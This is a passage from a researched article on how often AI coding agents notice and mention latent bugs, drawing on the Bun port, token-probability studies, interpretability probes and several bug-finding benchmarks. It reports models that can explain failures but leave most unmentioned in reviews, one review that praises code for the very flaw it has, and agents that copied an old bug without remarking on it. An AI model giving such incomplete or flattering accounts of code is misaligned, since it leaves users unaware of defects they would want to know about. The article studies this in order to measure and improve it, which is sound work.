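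michaellady (2026), in *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*, examined the project's files from outside. According to this analysis, agents that settled disagreements had to reject a claim unless they could verify it against the Zig code, and Bun's existing tests decided whether the translation was correct. AI agents did much of the research for the analysis, and its author has already withdrawn one claim, so its details call for caution. But Sumner likewise describes the old code and the old tests as the standard. Anthropic recommends a similar arrangement in its guide to large migrations, which tells developers to prepare a "judge" that can evaluate the original and the new code on equal terms. If no test covers an old bug, both versions pass.

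The agents copied at least one old bug from the Zig code into Rust. Bun stores long file names in a list that grows by adding blocks, up to a fixed number. An off-by-one error made the code go past the end of a table when the list was full. The list had room for about 8.4 million names in the Zig version, so hardly anybody would have encountered the error. But the agents left a temporary value for the block size in the Rust version, which reduced the limit to 270,272 names. Some projects needed more than that, and Bun crashed.

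The crash was the milder outcome. Rust's check stopped the program from going past the end of the table, but the Zig version for Linux and macOS had no such check and would have written into the memory after it.

Sumner says that two reviewing agents checked every line of the translation, but he doesn't mention any agent remarking on the off-by-one error. The episode is therefore a rare public example of an old bug that models read and apparently did not report. It is unclear whether they missed the error or noticed it and copied it as instructed.

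Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. Sumner shows a different bug that a reviewing agent caught in the new Rust code. The program passed a pipe, a channel for data between programs, to a library that would close it a moment later. Rust freed the pipe's memory immediately, so the library would have used freed memory and then tried to free it again. That bug is at least as subtle as a miscount. The agent that found it saw only the new code and was told to assume it was wrong. Nobody gave the translating agents a similar instruction about the Zig code.

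Sumner also writes that the Rust version so far fixes 128 bugs that people can reproduce in the last Zig release. He doesn't say how many of them an agent noticed and reported while translating, and he describes no individual case. In Zig, a programmer has to write an instruction wherever memory should be released, while Rust can release it automatically. Sumner credits this feature with ending several memory leaks, in which a program keeps memory it no longer needs. An old leak can disappear this way without anyone noticing that it existed. The team also searched for bugs deliberately by improving its leak-detection tool, running eleven rounds of security review and starting to fuzz every parser.

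In some places, it was debatable whether the old code had a bug. When Bun read text encoded in two-byte units, the Zig version ignored a leftover byte at the end, while the Rust version crashed. The team regarded the crash as a translation mistake and went back to ignoring the byte. An agent could have accurately reported the old behaviour as silent data loss, but the team evidently preferred ignoring the byte to raising an error.

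The agents may have commented on the Zig code in places that few people will ever read. According to michaellady, the team deleted its internal porting and audit notes just before the merge and then combined thousands of changes into one. Michaellady recovered several of the deleted documents, one of which lists 26 places where the Rust code behaved differently from the Zig code. Such a comparison can reveal translation errors but not bugs that both versions share.

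Bugs reported as found during unrelated work sometimes turn out to have come from an audit. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reports that Mark Russinovich gave Claude Opus 4.6 some forty-year-old machine code, which Claude converted into readable form and then analyzed for security problems. Claude found that when the program couldn't locate a destination line, it set its position to the following line, or past the end of the program, without giving an error. This finding would be fully unrequested if Russinovich had asked only for the conversion, but the mention of a security analysis suggests that he asked for one.

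### Which cases become public

Nearly all these accounts come from people with a reason to publish them. Anthropic sells the product that found the TrueNAS bug, and Sumner works for the company whose model translated Bun. Heelan and Valsorda weren't promoting a product, but both wrote because the result had changed their opinion of what the models could do. People whose agents add a feature and report nothing interesting about the old code have no reason to write about it.

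The missing sessions make it impossible to estimate a rate. Suppose that in one year agents read a file with a subtle old bug in 100,000 sessions. Developers would receive 1,000 correct reports if the agents reported the bug 1% of the time, and 20,000 if they reported it 20% of the time. Either number could easily lead to a few dozen impressive blog posts, so readers can't tell from the posts whether a model usually notices old bugs or almost never does.

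Bugs that a model misses are especially hard to collect because the user doesn't know about them. The developer at the clinic who gets a working spreadsheet option and no warning has no reason to suspect the text export. The off-by-one error in Bun became known only because a second mistake exposed it and Sumner published the details. An agent may also repair an old bug without mentioning it, and the user may never learn that the bug existed.

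False alarms go unrecorded for a different reason. A developer who spends ten minutes finding out that a reported bug isn't real will usually just move on. Unusually, Heelan published his false reports and empty runs along with his discovery. Without them, readers would know that o3 found a serious bug in the Linux kernel, but not that it missed a known, easier-to-reach bug in 92 of 100 attempts.

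Published stories also tend to be about bugs that are serious, old and easy to confirm. A forgotten edge case in a company's internal billing program may be just as hard to spot as a kernel vulnerability, but few outsiders would care about it, and the company may not want to discuss it. Even a collection of true anecdotes would therefore give a distorted picture of the bugs that agents mention in ordinary work.

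## Why a model may notice a bug and not mention it

The agents that translated Bun copied an off-by-one error into Rust, and the public record doesn't show whether they missed it or noticed it and followed their instructions anyway. Researchers can get closer to an answer in experiments, where they can measure the probability a model gives to each piece of code, examine the model's internal state, or ask it about the bug directly.

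### A wrong token can look unlikely

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a symbol. In the main phase of its training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a piece of code with n tokens, the predictions multiply to give a probability for the whole:

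P(t₁ … tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Each term after the first is the probability of one token given all the earlier ones. Researchers often convert a probability p into a measure of surprise, −log₂ p. A token with a probability of 0.95 has a surprise of about 0.07 bits, while one with a probability of 0.01 has about 6.6 bits.

*Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* (2024) explains why a token that a model rates as unlikely might indicate a bug. Models learn from large amounts of code with relatively few defects, so a faulty token is often one that seldom appears in that position. A model's predictions can therefore contain a sign of a bug even when it is reading the code for some other purpose.

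*AI Found a Bug in My Code* describes how a programmer accidentally found a sign that CodeGen, a language model from Salesforce, had noticed a bug. The programmer gave the model a short file and compared the probability of each token with that of the token CodeGen would have chosen. The file contained a loop that notifies a list of listeners, which are functions to be called when something happens. Before calling each listener, the loop checked that it was still on the list. If it wasn't, the code ran "return", which ends the whole function, so the remaining listeners were never notified. CodeGen preferred the correct command, "continue", which skips one listener and goes on to the next.

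The programmer had added comments to help the model, including one explaining that the check was for cases where a listener disappeared during the loop. Most of the code around the comments then looked less suspicious, but the faulty "return" looked more suspicious because it conflicted with part of the invariant, which was now written in the comment.

This was one bug in one small file, and the programmer published it because the method had worked. CodeGen didn't report anything. The programmer displayed the probabilities as colours and looked at the reddest word. Someone using a coding agent normally sees only its messages and edits, so a low probability helps them only if it somehow leads the model to mention the bug.

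A larger, earlier study, *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2015), found the same tendency in much simpler models. It examined 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects, using a model that predicted each token from the few before it and from patterns in nearby code. Lines that programmers later fixed were harder for the model to predict than other lines, and became easier to predict after the fix. Inspecting the least predictable lines first would find bugs about as efficiently as using PMD and FindBugs, two programs that scan code for known kinds of mistake. But Ray and colleagues expected this method to flag a lot of unusual but correct code and to miss many bugs in ordinary-looking code.

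### Older models carried on as if the code were correct

A model can give a wrong token a low probability and still continue as though the right one were there. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues showed this with short programming exercises in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023). They replaced one operator in each correct solution with its opposite, such as "not equal" with "equal", and asked models to finish the code from a point after the change. A version of CodeGen passed the tests 54.9% of the time with the original beginning and 3.1% with the altered one, which was worse than the 9.3% with no beginning at all.

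One exercise asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. To avoid comparing a number with itself, the program checks that the two positions are "not equal". The altered version checks that they are "equal", so it compares each number only with itself. Dinh and colleagues report a probability of 0.01 for the wrong operator and 0.95 for the right one. CodeGen nevertheless finished the function in the usual way, without correcting or working around the mistake.

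In 90% of the cases where CodeGen succeeded with the correct beginning and failed with the altered one, its most common completion was the same for both. Dinh and colleagues also took the completions CodeGen had written for the altered code and attached them to the correct beginnings. The pass rate rose from 3.1% to 40.8%, so many of the completions suited the correct program.

The result was different for real mistakes from programming contests. When attached to the correct beginnings, completions written for the faulty beginnings passed only 4.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% for completions written for the correct ones. CodeGen evidently wasn't just writing the correct ending after the faulty code. The mistakes may have changed what it wrote, or the two beginnings may have differed in other ways that made the endings incompatible.

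Dinh and colleagues also used the probabilities to locate the bugs. They subtracted each token's probability from that of the token the model rated most likely in that position. They used this gap because an unlikely token isn't necessarily a bug. If a programmer could equally well have chosen any of twenty variable names, each has a probability of only 0.05, but the gap is zero. For the wrong operator above, the gap is 0.95 − 0.01, or 0.94. The method picked the right line for about 82% of the artificial bugs and 53% of the contest mistakes. These programs were short, however, and each was known to contain a bug.

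Deciding whether there is a bug at all is harder. When Dinh and colleagues had a model rewrite the most suspicious line in every contest program, the pass rate for programs that began correctly fell from 37.8% to 8.6%. Rewriting only lines with gaps above 0.9 avoided nearly all of this drop, but it raised the pass rate for programs with faulty beginnings only from 4.3% to 7.2%.

Some bugs look like ordinary code to a model. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven models the code that came before a known bug in a Java project and had them write the next line. On average, the models produced about as many buggy lines as correct ones, 149 and 151. Of their mistakes, 44% were identical to the original programmer's, and for GPT-4o the figure was 83%. In one example, the programmer had prepared to step through two shapes but used the first shape both times, and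 GPT-3.5 made the same mistake.

Guo and colleagues attribute this to buggy code in the training data. The bugs came from a public collection that researchers use heavily, so the models may have memorized particular lines. Alternatively, the mistakes may be easy to make. Either way, a model is unlikely to treat a line in somebody else's file as unusual if it would write the same line itself.

The studies by Ray and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues also left out bugs that programmers fixed only by adding lines. Token probability is a poor guide to these bugs because there is no wrong token to examine. The clinic's text export lacks the step that writes the last, partly filled batch, and Apache Camel's file copy lacked the loop to copy the rest of a large file. A model may give some probability to the missing code where it belongs, but a reader who checks only the tokens on the page can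 easily overlook that.

### Signals inside newer models

These completion studies are out of date. Dinh and colleagues used models from 2022 that mainly continued text, and the newest main model in Guo and colleagues' study was GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues also told the chat models to return only code, without comments, so a model that noticed a problem could not mention it without breaking the instructions. A current coding agent can reason before it acts, run the code and write comments to the user.

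Newer agents still repeat human mistakes. Patel and colleagues describe a change to aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, that stopped cancelled requests from releasing a connection too early. The change also wrongly made closing a connection work like releasing it, and a later change made the two behave differently again. Given the original task, Claude Opus 5 took the same approach as the human developer and introduced the same defect.

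Researchers have looked for signs of code errors inside models as well as in their output, for example with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the numbers inside a model as it processes text. According to *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026), earlier work found an internal signal that ranked a correct program above an incorrect one for the same task, when neither the model's output probability nor its stated confidence did. This suggests that a model can contain information about an error that doesn't appear in its answers. But the best accuracy ranged from 41% to 63% depending on the model and the test, and the signal may partly have reflected incidental differences between the programs.

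*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into distinct features. In Google's Gemma-2, some features predicted incorrect code with an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1. Features for correct code reached only 0.504, so errors were easier to detect than correctness. The error signal still worked after training had turned the base model into a chat model.

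Both results come from experiments on solutions to set tasks. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a probe to predict, before a model has written anything, whether its first attempt will pass, so the probe can't be detecting a fault in existing code. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) is closer to the clinic's case because it looks for features that differ between existing Java functions and their repaired versions.

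Even a probe that accurately detects bugs would not show whether the model uses that information. Researchers train the probe on examples they have already labelled as correct or faulty. The model has no such labels, and the information a probe extracts may not affect what the model writes.

### Bugs that models explain when asked

"The Bug That Shipped", which Vagabond Research first published on X in March 2026, examines the gap between volunteering a problem and explaining it on request. The experiment used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, all set to reason at length before answering. Each model reviewed its code in the same session it had written it. As in the retry example, the models could explain critical failures when asked, but they raised only 13% of them in open reviews.

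The size of the gap depended on the problem. One task was a scheduler that runs jobs such as sending a daily email. The models added a lock to stop two threads from changing the task list at once, but the lock worked only within one running copy of the program. A company that ran two copies would send every email twice and might charge customers twice. Four of the five models never raised this problem in open review, and the fifth raised it 8% of the time. All five explained it when asked about running two copies.

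Models mentioned the missing random delay in the retry function more often, between 4% and 63% of the time, and caught ordinary errors in logic or error handling fairly reliably. Vagabond Research concludes that the gap grows the further a problem is from the code itself. No model was best on every problem. Opus 4.6 mentioned the missing delay least often but caught a thread-safety problem 99% of the time.

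The 13% is therefore a poor estimate for a bug like the clinic's missing batch, which is an ordinary mistake in a loop. Some of the omissions may also have been reasonable, because a scheduler that runs as a single copy for ten users doesn't have the problem. The code alone doesn't show how many copies a company will run.

Vagabond Research interprets the results as proof that the models had the knowledge all along. This is fair if "knowledge" means being able to explain the failure once told the circumstances, but it doesn't follow that the models noticed the failure during the open review and chose to omit it. In another task, the models wrote a function that exports a database table to a text file. The code loaded the entire table into memory first, which would crash most servers if the table were large enough. A review praised the code for handling one row at a time. When asked about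 500 million rows, the same models calculated that the data would take about 500 GB and recommended the right fix. A model that had noticed the problem during the review would be unlikely to praise the code for avoiding it.

The 13% depends on both how many failures the models noticed and how many of those they mentioned. They could have noticed 13% of the failures and mentioned all of them, noticed 26% and mentioned half, or noticed every failure and mentioned 13%. Distinguishing these possibilities would require checking whether the failures appeared in the models' reasoning during the open reviews, and Vagabond Research reports no such check.

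### Bugs that agents fail to foresee

In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel and colleagues used pairs of pull requests in which the second repaired a defect in the first. They gave agents the first task from each pair and checked whether the agents avoided the defect. Automated judges and test runs reduced 11,609 possible pairs to 492, and the final benchmark has 212, from 35 open-source projects in four programming languages. The repair came a median of 88 days after the first pull request.

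An agent counts as showing foresight only if it completes the original task and avoids the later defect. On average, eleven models solved the task 60.7% of the time but did both only 14.8% of the time. The best, Claude Opus 5, did both in 24.5% of cases. It solved 77.8% of the tasks, so it avoided the later defect in about a third of those it solved.

The study estimates that a developer would need less than fifteen minutes for 59% of the later fixes. In one case, all eleven models failed to foresee a problem that takes one line to fix. The task was to reorder some steps in a Python library, and the new order meant that the program would read the user's input twice. Some users supply a generator, which produces its items only once, so the second reading would find nothing. The agents' foresight rate was 12.5% for silent defects and 18.5% for defects that cause an error message.

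Patel and colleagues then gave five of the models a description of the defect and asked them to repair it. The models succeeded 91.2% of the time, while their foresight rate was 19.9%, so the difficulty was mostly in identifying the defect.

They also tested two ways to encourage foresight. In a proactive prompt, they asked the agent to consider edge cases that the task description might not mention. In self-review, the agent ran its harness's review command after finishing the work and fixed the problems it found.

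| Model | Setting | Task solved | Task solved and defect avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No intervention | 84.4% | 18.4% |
| | Proactive prompt | 82.6% | 31.6% |
| | Self-review | 69.8% | 24.1% |
| | Both | 70.3% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | No intervention | 77.8% | 24.5% |
| | Proactive prompt | 75.5% | 32.6% |
| | Self-review | 68.4% | 35.9% |
| | Both | 64.6% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No intervention | 59.9% | 17.0% |
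| | Proactive prompt | 44.8% | 13.7% |
| | Self-review | 57.1% | 18.4% |
| | Both | 42.5% | 14.2% |

In these results, review commands improved foresight for all three models, though only slightly for Sonnet 5, which contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that they don't. Every intervention also made the agents worse at the original task. With the proactive prompt, for example, Opus 5 avoided the aiohttp defect but made extra changes that broke the original task's tests.

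These tests score an agent's code but not its messages. An agent that wrote "this will fail if the user supplies a generator" and left the code unchanged would get no credit, although the warning would have been useful to its user. An agent could also pass by writing cautious code without identifying the particular bug.

### From the model's own code to human code

Both studies concern code that a model has just written, so their rates don't directly apply to old human code. Models do seem able to deal with known bugs in human code as well. When Patel and colleagues described the defects, the agents were working on projects that still contained the human developers' mistakes. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), which uses real bugs from open-source web applications, similarly found that agents passed about 96% of tasks when given a detailed description.

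It is harder to say how often a model would notice an old bug without being asked to look for it. A model that reviews its own work in the same session still has the reasoning that led to its mistake in its context, and may repeat that reasoning. It might notice bugs more often in code that someone else wrote.

Other differences make an unrequested finding less likely. The models in Vagabond Research's experiment were explicitly asked for a review, and Patel and colleagues' agents were responsible for the code they wrote. An agent that adds a spreadsheet option has neither reason to examine the old text export closely, and it might read only part of the file. I therefore expect agents to raise deployment problems in old code even less often than the 13% in the open reviews, but this is a guess from two indirect studies.

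### Four explanations for silence

Limited attention is the explanation with the best evidence, but it mostly explains why a model fails to notice a bug. It is less able to explain why a model would leave out a bug it had noticed, since mentioning one takes only a sentence. In Heelan's experiment, o3 found a known kernel bug less often when it had more code to read. Paina and colleagues found that agents asked to audit a whole project stopped after a handful of findings. The drawbacks of the proactive prompt and self-review also suggest that looking for further problems competes with the main task.

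Instructions to stay within the task are a more natural explanation for a model that notices a bug and says nothing. Guo and colleagues' ban on comments is an extreme example. Many such instructions are milder, like the one in Zed's prompt that forbids unrelated fixes but lets the agent mention bugs. Patel and colleagues found that changing the instructions can affect how agents handle unstated problems, but they didn't count remarks or test an instruction to stay within the task. Such instructions can't explain the omissions in Vagabond Research's open reviews, because the models were invited to raise any concern.

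Training may also discourage remarks. Developers often train coding models on tasks where automated tests determine the reward. If the tests check only the spreadsheet option, a model that also warns about the text export gets no extra reward, and may lose some if it spends effort on the old code and makes a mistake in the new. Patel and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Qwen3.8 Flash Next solved the most tasks, 92.0%, but showed less foresight than Opus 5, which solved fewer. The two models differ in many other ways, though. An experiment that trained two copies of one model, rewarded only one for correct remarks, and compared what they report would give stronger evidence, but none of these studies did that.

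A model may also treat existing code as correct because it is already there. CodeGen's unchanged completions fit this explanation, although CodeGen is an old model and most of the bugs were artificial. The Bun translation fits it too, since agents told to follow the Zig code copied its error, while agents told to distrust the Rust code found bugs. But the two groups had different tasks and looked at different bugs, so comparing them can't show how much the instructions mattered.

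### How much more mentioning would help

The value of getting models to speak up depends on how often they reach that point. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a 0.30 chance of reading the faulty code, a 0.40 chance of then noticing the bug, and a 0.50 chance of mentioning what it notices. The chance that the user hears about the bug is

0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.06

In 1,000 such sessions, the agent would read the faulty code in 300, notice the bug in 120 and mention it in 60. If a new instruction made the agent mention every bug it noticed, the chance that the user hears about the bug would double to 0.30 × 0.40 × 1, or 0.12. Users in the other 880 sessions would still not hear about it. Doubling the chance that the agent reads the code would have the same effect. If the agent instead noticed the bug every time it read the code, but still mentioned only half the bugs it noticed,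 the chance would rise to 0.15.

Real instructions are unlikely to change only one of these numbers. An agent told to report oddities may examine the code more carefully and notice more bugs. It may also report more things that aren't bugs, which this calculation leaves out.

No published experiment appears to have measured these steps directly by giving an agent an unrelated task in files with a known old bug and recording whether it mentions the bug. Patel and colleagues' collection would be a good starting point, because the defects in its projects remained for a median of 88 days before people found and fixed them. Researchers could take a version of a project that still contains its defect and give an agent a different task in the same file. They could then check the log for whether the agent opened the faulty code, its written reasoning for signs that it noticed the bug, and its final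 message for whether it told the user. They could also run the same task on the repaired code to measure how often the agent reports a bug that isn't there.

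## How many bugs models find when told to look

The closest large-scale evidence on bugs that models find without being asked comes from audits, where they are told to look. An agent that is only looking for bugs should find at least as many as one that reads the same code while doing unrelated work, such as adding a spreadsheet option. If so, audit results give a rough upper limit on how many bugs an agent would find during unrelated work.

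The assumption could be wrong for two reasons. An agent auditing a whole project has to cover hundreds of files, while one building a feature may study three or four closely. A developer's task may also lead the agent to run the program, whereas auditing agents mostly read it. At the clinic, an agent testing its new spreadsheet option might export 250 appointments in both formats and see that the text file has only 200. An auditing agent could read the same loop and think it is correct.

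### Past repairs without the bug report

Li and colleagues built their benchmark, Active-SWE, from pull requests in 87 popular open-source projects. Each pull request had fixed a bug described in an issue report. Three language models voted on each bug's type, and the researchers kept the bugs that fit one of six categories. For each bug, they restored the project to its state before the fix, withheld the report, and gave the agent a list of the files that the human fix had changed.

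An agent resolved a task only if its version passed all the tests that came with the repair. Some of these tests reproduce the bug, while others check that the rest of the program still works. The main results come from 400 of the benchmark's 1,663 tasks. Of these, 300 use a single repair and 100 combine two repairs that the same project made close together.

The list of files is a big hint, because the median project in the single-repair tasks has 910 files and about 193,000 lines of code, while the median repair changes 12 lines in one file. Even so, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved only 20.0% of the 400 tasks. GPT-5.5 resolved 18.5%, and the weakest model resolved 5.0%.

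Li and colleagues ran some of the tasks both with and without the bug report. Opus 4.8 resolved 59% of them with the report and 26% without it. GLM-5.2, an open model, fell from 58% to 17%. The two models were almost equally good at fixing a bug that somebody had described, but Opus 4.8 did clearly better when they had to find the bug first.

An agent can notice a bug without resolving the task, because the tests may reject its repair. An issue report often explains what result people want as well as what is wrong. Opus 4.8 edited 29.1% of the places that the human repairs had changed, so it may have noticed somewhat more bugs than it fixed, though an agent can also edit the right lines for the wrong reason.

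On the full collection, Kimi-K2.6 resolved 13.8% of the tasks that needed one repair and only 1.2% of those that needed two. Most of the drop probably comes from requiring two successes, since a model with an independent 13.8% chance of fixing each bug would fix both about 1.9% of the time.

The harness, the program around the model, also made a large difference. On a subset of the tasks, Opus 4.8 resolved 21% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but 11% and 12% in two other harnesses. The scores therefore measure the model and harness together.

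### Bugs that nobody had recorded

An agent told to fix every serious bug in a file may fix one that isn't in the benchmark's records. Li and colleagues therefore asked each model to write a reproducing test for every bug it claimed to have fixed, using the model's own repair as the fix. A separate model, Qwen3.5-397B, judged whether the tests demonstrated real bugs. Opus 4.8 backed every claimed bug with a valid test in 75.0% of its tasks, compared with 69.0% for GLM-5.2 and 65.5% for GPT-5.5.

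These percentages don't show how often the models found something new. Human experts compared the validated bugs with the recorded ones and found that 48.0% of Opus 4.8's were already recorded, against 9.6% of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 also had more validated bugs per task, 3.0 against 1.2. That works out to about 2.7 unrecorded bugs per task for GPT-5.5 and 0.6 for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 would therefore rank first by recorded bugs but well behind GPT-5.5 by unrecorded ones.

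The evidence for the additional bugs is weaker because the same model wrote the repair and the test. Suppose a model changes the clinic's export to list patients alphabetically and writes a test that requires alphabetical order. The test fails before the change and passes afterwards, even if the clinic wanted the old order. The judging model is supposed to reject such cases. In one comparison, its overall pass rate was 69% and the human experts' was 68%, but they may not have accepted the same bugs.

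*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) counts every distinct crash that a model can trigger instead of using a fixed list of bugs, because a test with one predefined target gives no credit for other valid crashes. Like ordinary fuzzing, this method misses bugs that don't cause a crash.

### Twenty projects and the bugs their maintainers fixed

Every task in Active-SWE directs the agent to a file with a known bug. Paina and colleagues' benchmark, PROBE, measures how many bugs agents find in a whole project. Nobody has a complete list of a project's bugs, so they compiled their list in hindsight, by examining the 13,254 changes that developers made to the benchmark's 20 projects in the eighteen months after 1 January 2025.

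Language models identified 4,296 changes that repaired bugs and separated those that repaired more than one. The researchers then traced each bug to the corresponding lines in the old code and dropped it if those lines didn't exist yet. A coding agent with the project's full history checked whether the bug was already present on the first day. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 2,457 bugs.

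The agents saw only the January 2025 code and had no access to its history or the internet, so they couldn't look up the fixes. To score a report, the researchers compared its location, wording and code with those of the bugs on the list. If the report had something in common with a listed bug, Gemini 3.5 Flash decided whether fixing one would also fix the other. In a trial with 67 matches that experts had confirmed, it found about 98% of them and made almost no false matches, so matching errors are unlikely to explain the low scores.

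### Fewer files at a time

When Paina and colleagues asked an agent to audit a whole project in one session, it found less than 1% of the bugs on the list.

The researchers then divided the 4,468 source files into 740 groups and gave each group to a new session. Large files with many connections to the rest of the program usually got a session to themselves, while smaller files shared one with others from the same folder. In the full version of the harness, the agent also received a description of the project, the complete text of its assigned files and excerpts from related code elsewhere.

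| Model | Set-up | Recall | Precision | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | One session per project | 0.6% | 17.4% | 86 |
| | Separate sessions, file names only | 5.3% | 8.0% | 1,656 |
| | Separate sessions with full context | 7.9% | 5.8% | 3,472 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | One session per project | 0.9% | 32.3% | 65 |
| | Separate sessions, file names only | 5.8% | 8.3% | 1,826 |
| | Separate sessions with full context | 7.6% | 7.0% | 2,774 |

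Dividing the files produced most of the gain, and the extra context added less. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest recall in the study, 20.8%, with the full harness and high reasoning effort. The researchers didn't run Sol with one session per project, so it is unknown how much dividing the files helped that model. No model exceeded 8.1% precision with the full harness on all 20 projects.

Li and colleagues found the same effect on a smaller scale. They ran GLM-5.2 on two mature projects, pflag and Click, with ten recorded bugs each. The model resolved none of the bugs when it reviewed a whole project at once. When it reviewed all the files about two at a time, it resolved two bugs in pflag and one in Click. Three bugs out of twenty is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the much larger result from PROBE.

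They also tested how quickly performance falls as the list of files grows. GLM-5.2 resolved 15.0% of a set of tasks both with the original list and with five irrelevant files added. The rate fell to 12.5% with ten added files, 10.0% with twenty and 2.5% with the whole project. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the set had about 40 tasks and that successes fell from six to one. The share of tasks in which valid tests supported all the model's claimed bugs also fell, from 70% to 15%.

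These results show that a one-session audit of a whole project is a poor upper limit on how many bugs an agent could notice during unrelated work. An agent adding the spreadsheet option opens only the few files it needs, which narrows its attention. If one of them contains an old bug, the agent might have a better chance of noticing it than an agent auditing the entire program. The file-by-file results are a more sensible upper limit, although those agents were given the faulty file and told to look for faults.

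### Why most findings match nothing on the list

In Paina and colleagues' study, Sol's best run produced 8,285 findings, about 93% of which matched no bug that maintainers fixed. The number was this high partly because Paina and colleagues told agents to report every plausible bug, including speculative ones, and to mark their confidence in each. A separate check would remove the false alarms later.

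Most of the unmatched findings still appear to be real. The researchers gave their panel of AI judges 100 findings from each of nine models. The panel confirmed 96% of the findings that matched the list and 84% of those that didn't, or about 85% overall. This rate varied widely between models, with 95% for GPT-5.4 and for Sol at medium effort but only 64% for Claude Sonnet 5.

One of the researchers also graded 180 of these findings without seeing the panel's verdicts. Where both reached a decision, they agreed on 93%. But all nine disagreements were findings that the panel accepted and the researcher rejected. The researcher couldn't decide on 43 findings and judged 103 of the other 137, or 75%, to be real. The panel may therefore be somewhat lenient, which would fit a warning in *AnyPoC* (2026) that simple AI agents are biased towards success when they check bug reports. Even 75% is far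 above the 7% or so that match the list.

High validity and low precision can coexist because bugs often go unfixed for much longer than eighteen months. Paina and colleagues estimated how many of the January 2025 bugs maintainers would eventually fix. They measured time in bug-fixing changes rather than days, because projects have busy and quiet months, and fitted three kinds of curve to the rate at which the old bugs disappeared. The curves predict that maintainers will have fixed 5,195 to 5,884 of the bugs after five years and 7,197 to 9,389 after ten.

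Only 2,457 bugs are on the list, so even a perfect bug finder would have a measured precision of 47% if there are 5,195 bugs in total, the lowest of these estimates, and 26% if there are 9,389, the highest. Agents, at about 7%, are still far below that range.

The estimate is reasonable over a few years but useless over the long run. When the researchers fitted the curves to only the first half of each project's changes, the best curve predicted that maintainers would fix 1,008 bugs in the second half, and they actually fixed 1,049. But the predictions for the total number of bugs that maintainers would ever fix range from about 13,000 to almost 750,000.

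The same curves suggest that maintainers will fix only 21–27% of the agents' reported bugs within ten years, if agents match later repairs as often as they matched earlier ones. About 85% of the reports are valid, so at the present pace more than two-thirds of the real bugs would still be in the code after a decade.

Paina and colleagues interpret this as a difference in priorities. They argue that if maintainers merely lacked time, they would leave the same types of bugs as they fix, but the types differ. Their argument doesn't consider how maintainers learn about bugs. Maintainers can't fix bugs nobody has noticed, and users tend to notice missing features and error messages before slightly wrong results. The list may therefore reflect how noticeable bugs are as much as how important they are. If so, a low match rate is less worrying for unrequested findings, because latent bugs are by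 definition ones people have overlooked.

### The types of bug that agents report and miss

Paina and colleagues used language models to sort the bugs into 33 types. All the agents reported a similar mix of types, which differed from the mix that maintainers fixed.

| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
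| Unhandled extreme value, such as zero or an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Faulty text-matching pattern | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| No code for one supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Wrong description of the data a public function accepts or returns | 4.5% | 1.1% |

Agents concentrated on faults that a reader can recognise within a few lines, such as a "less than" that should be "less than or equal". They reported relatively few bugs caused by missing code, which leave no faulty line to notice. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with many additional bugs in logic and data flow but few in rules specific to a program's purpose.

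An average agent run contained about 4,950 findings, roughly twice the number of maintainers' fixes. Although missing code for a supported input made up a smaller share of the agents' findings, they therefore still reported about 400 cases, close to the maintainers' 439. Agents reported far fewer missing table entries, with an average of 38 compared with the maintainers' 124.

Agents and maintainers also found different bugs within the same type. For the median type, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped 6.3 times as much with each other as with the maintainers' list. So when one agent misses a bug, another agent is more likely to miss it too than if their misses were independent.

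### The same audit, run again

Repeated runs of the same model get almost the same score but report noticeably different bugs. Paina and colleagues ran Luna ten times and Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, five times. Each model's recall varied by well under one percentage point between runs. But on average, a second run repeated only 57% of the findings from a Luna run and 63% of those from a Muse Spark run.

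Combining runs therefore uncovers more bugs. Muse Spark had an average recall of 15.9% in a single run, and its five runs together reached 26.7%, higher than any single run in the study, but they also produced 15,233 distinct findings. Keeping only the findings that recur uncovers fewer bugs but raises precision. The findings that Luna reported in all ten runs had a precision of 10.5%, compared with an average of 7.0% for one run.

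The easiest bugs are also mostly the same for different models. Another model found a bug on the list 87% of the time when Luna found it in all nine runs used for this comparison, and 5% of the time when Luna never found it.

The researchers described this pattern with a statistical model that gives each possible finding its own probability of appearing in a run. The best-fitting version has a core of findings that appear nearly every time and an unlimited number of rare ones. Over many runs, the number of distinct findings grows in proportion to r^σ, where r is the number of runs and σ is about 0.29 for Luna. Doubling Luna's runs therefore increases that number by about 22%.

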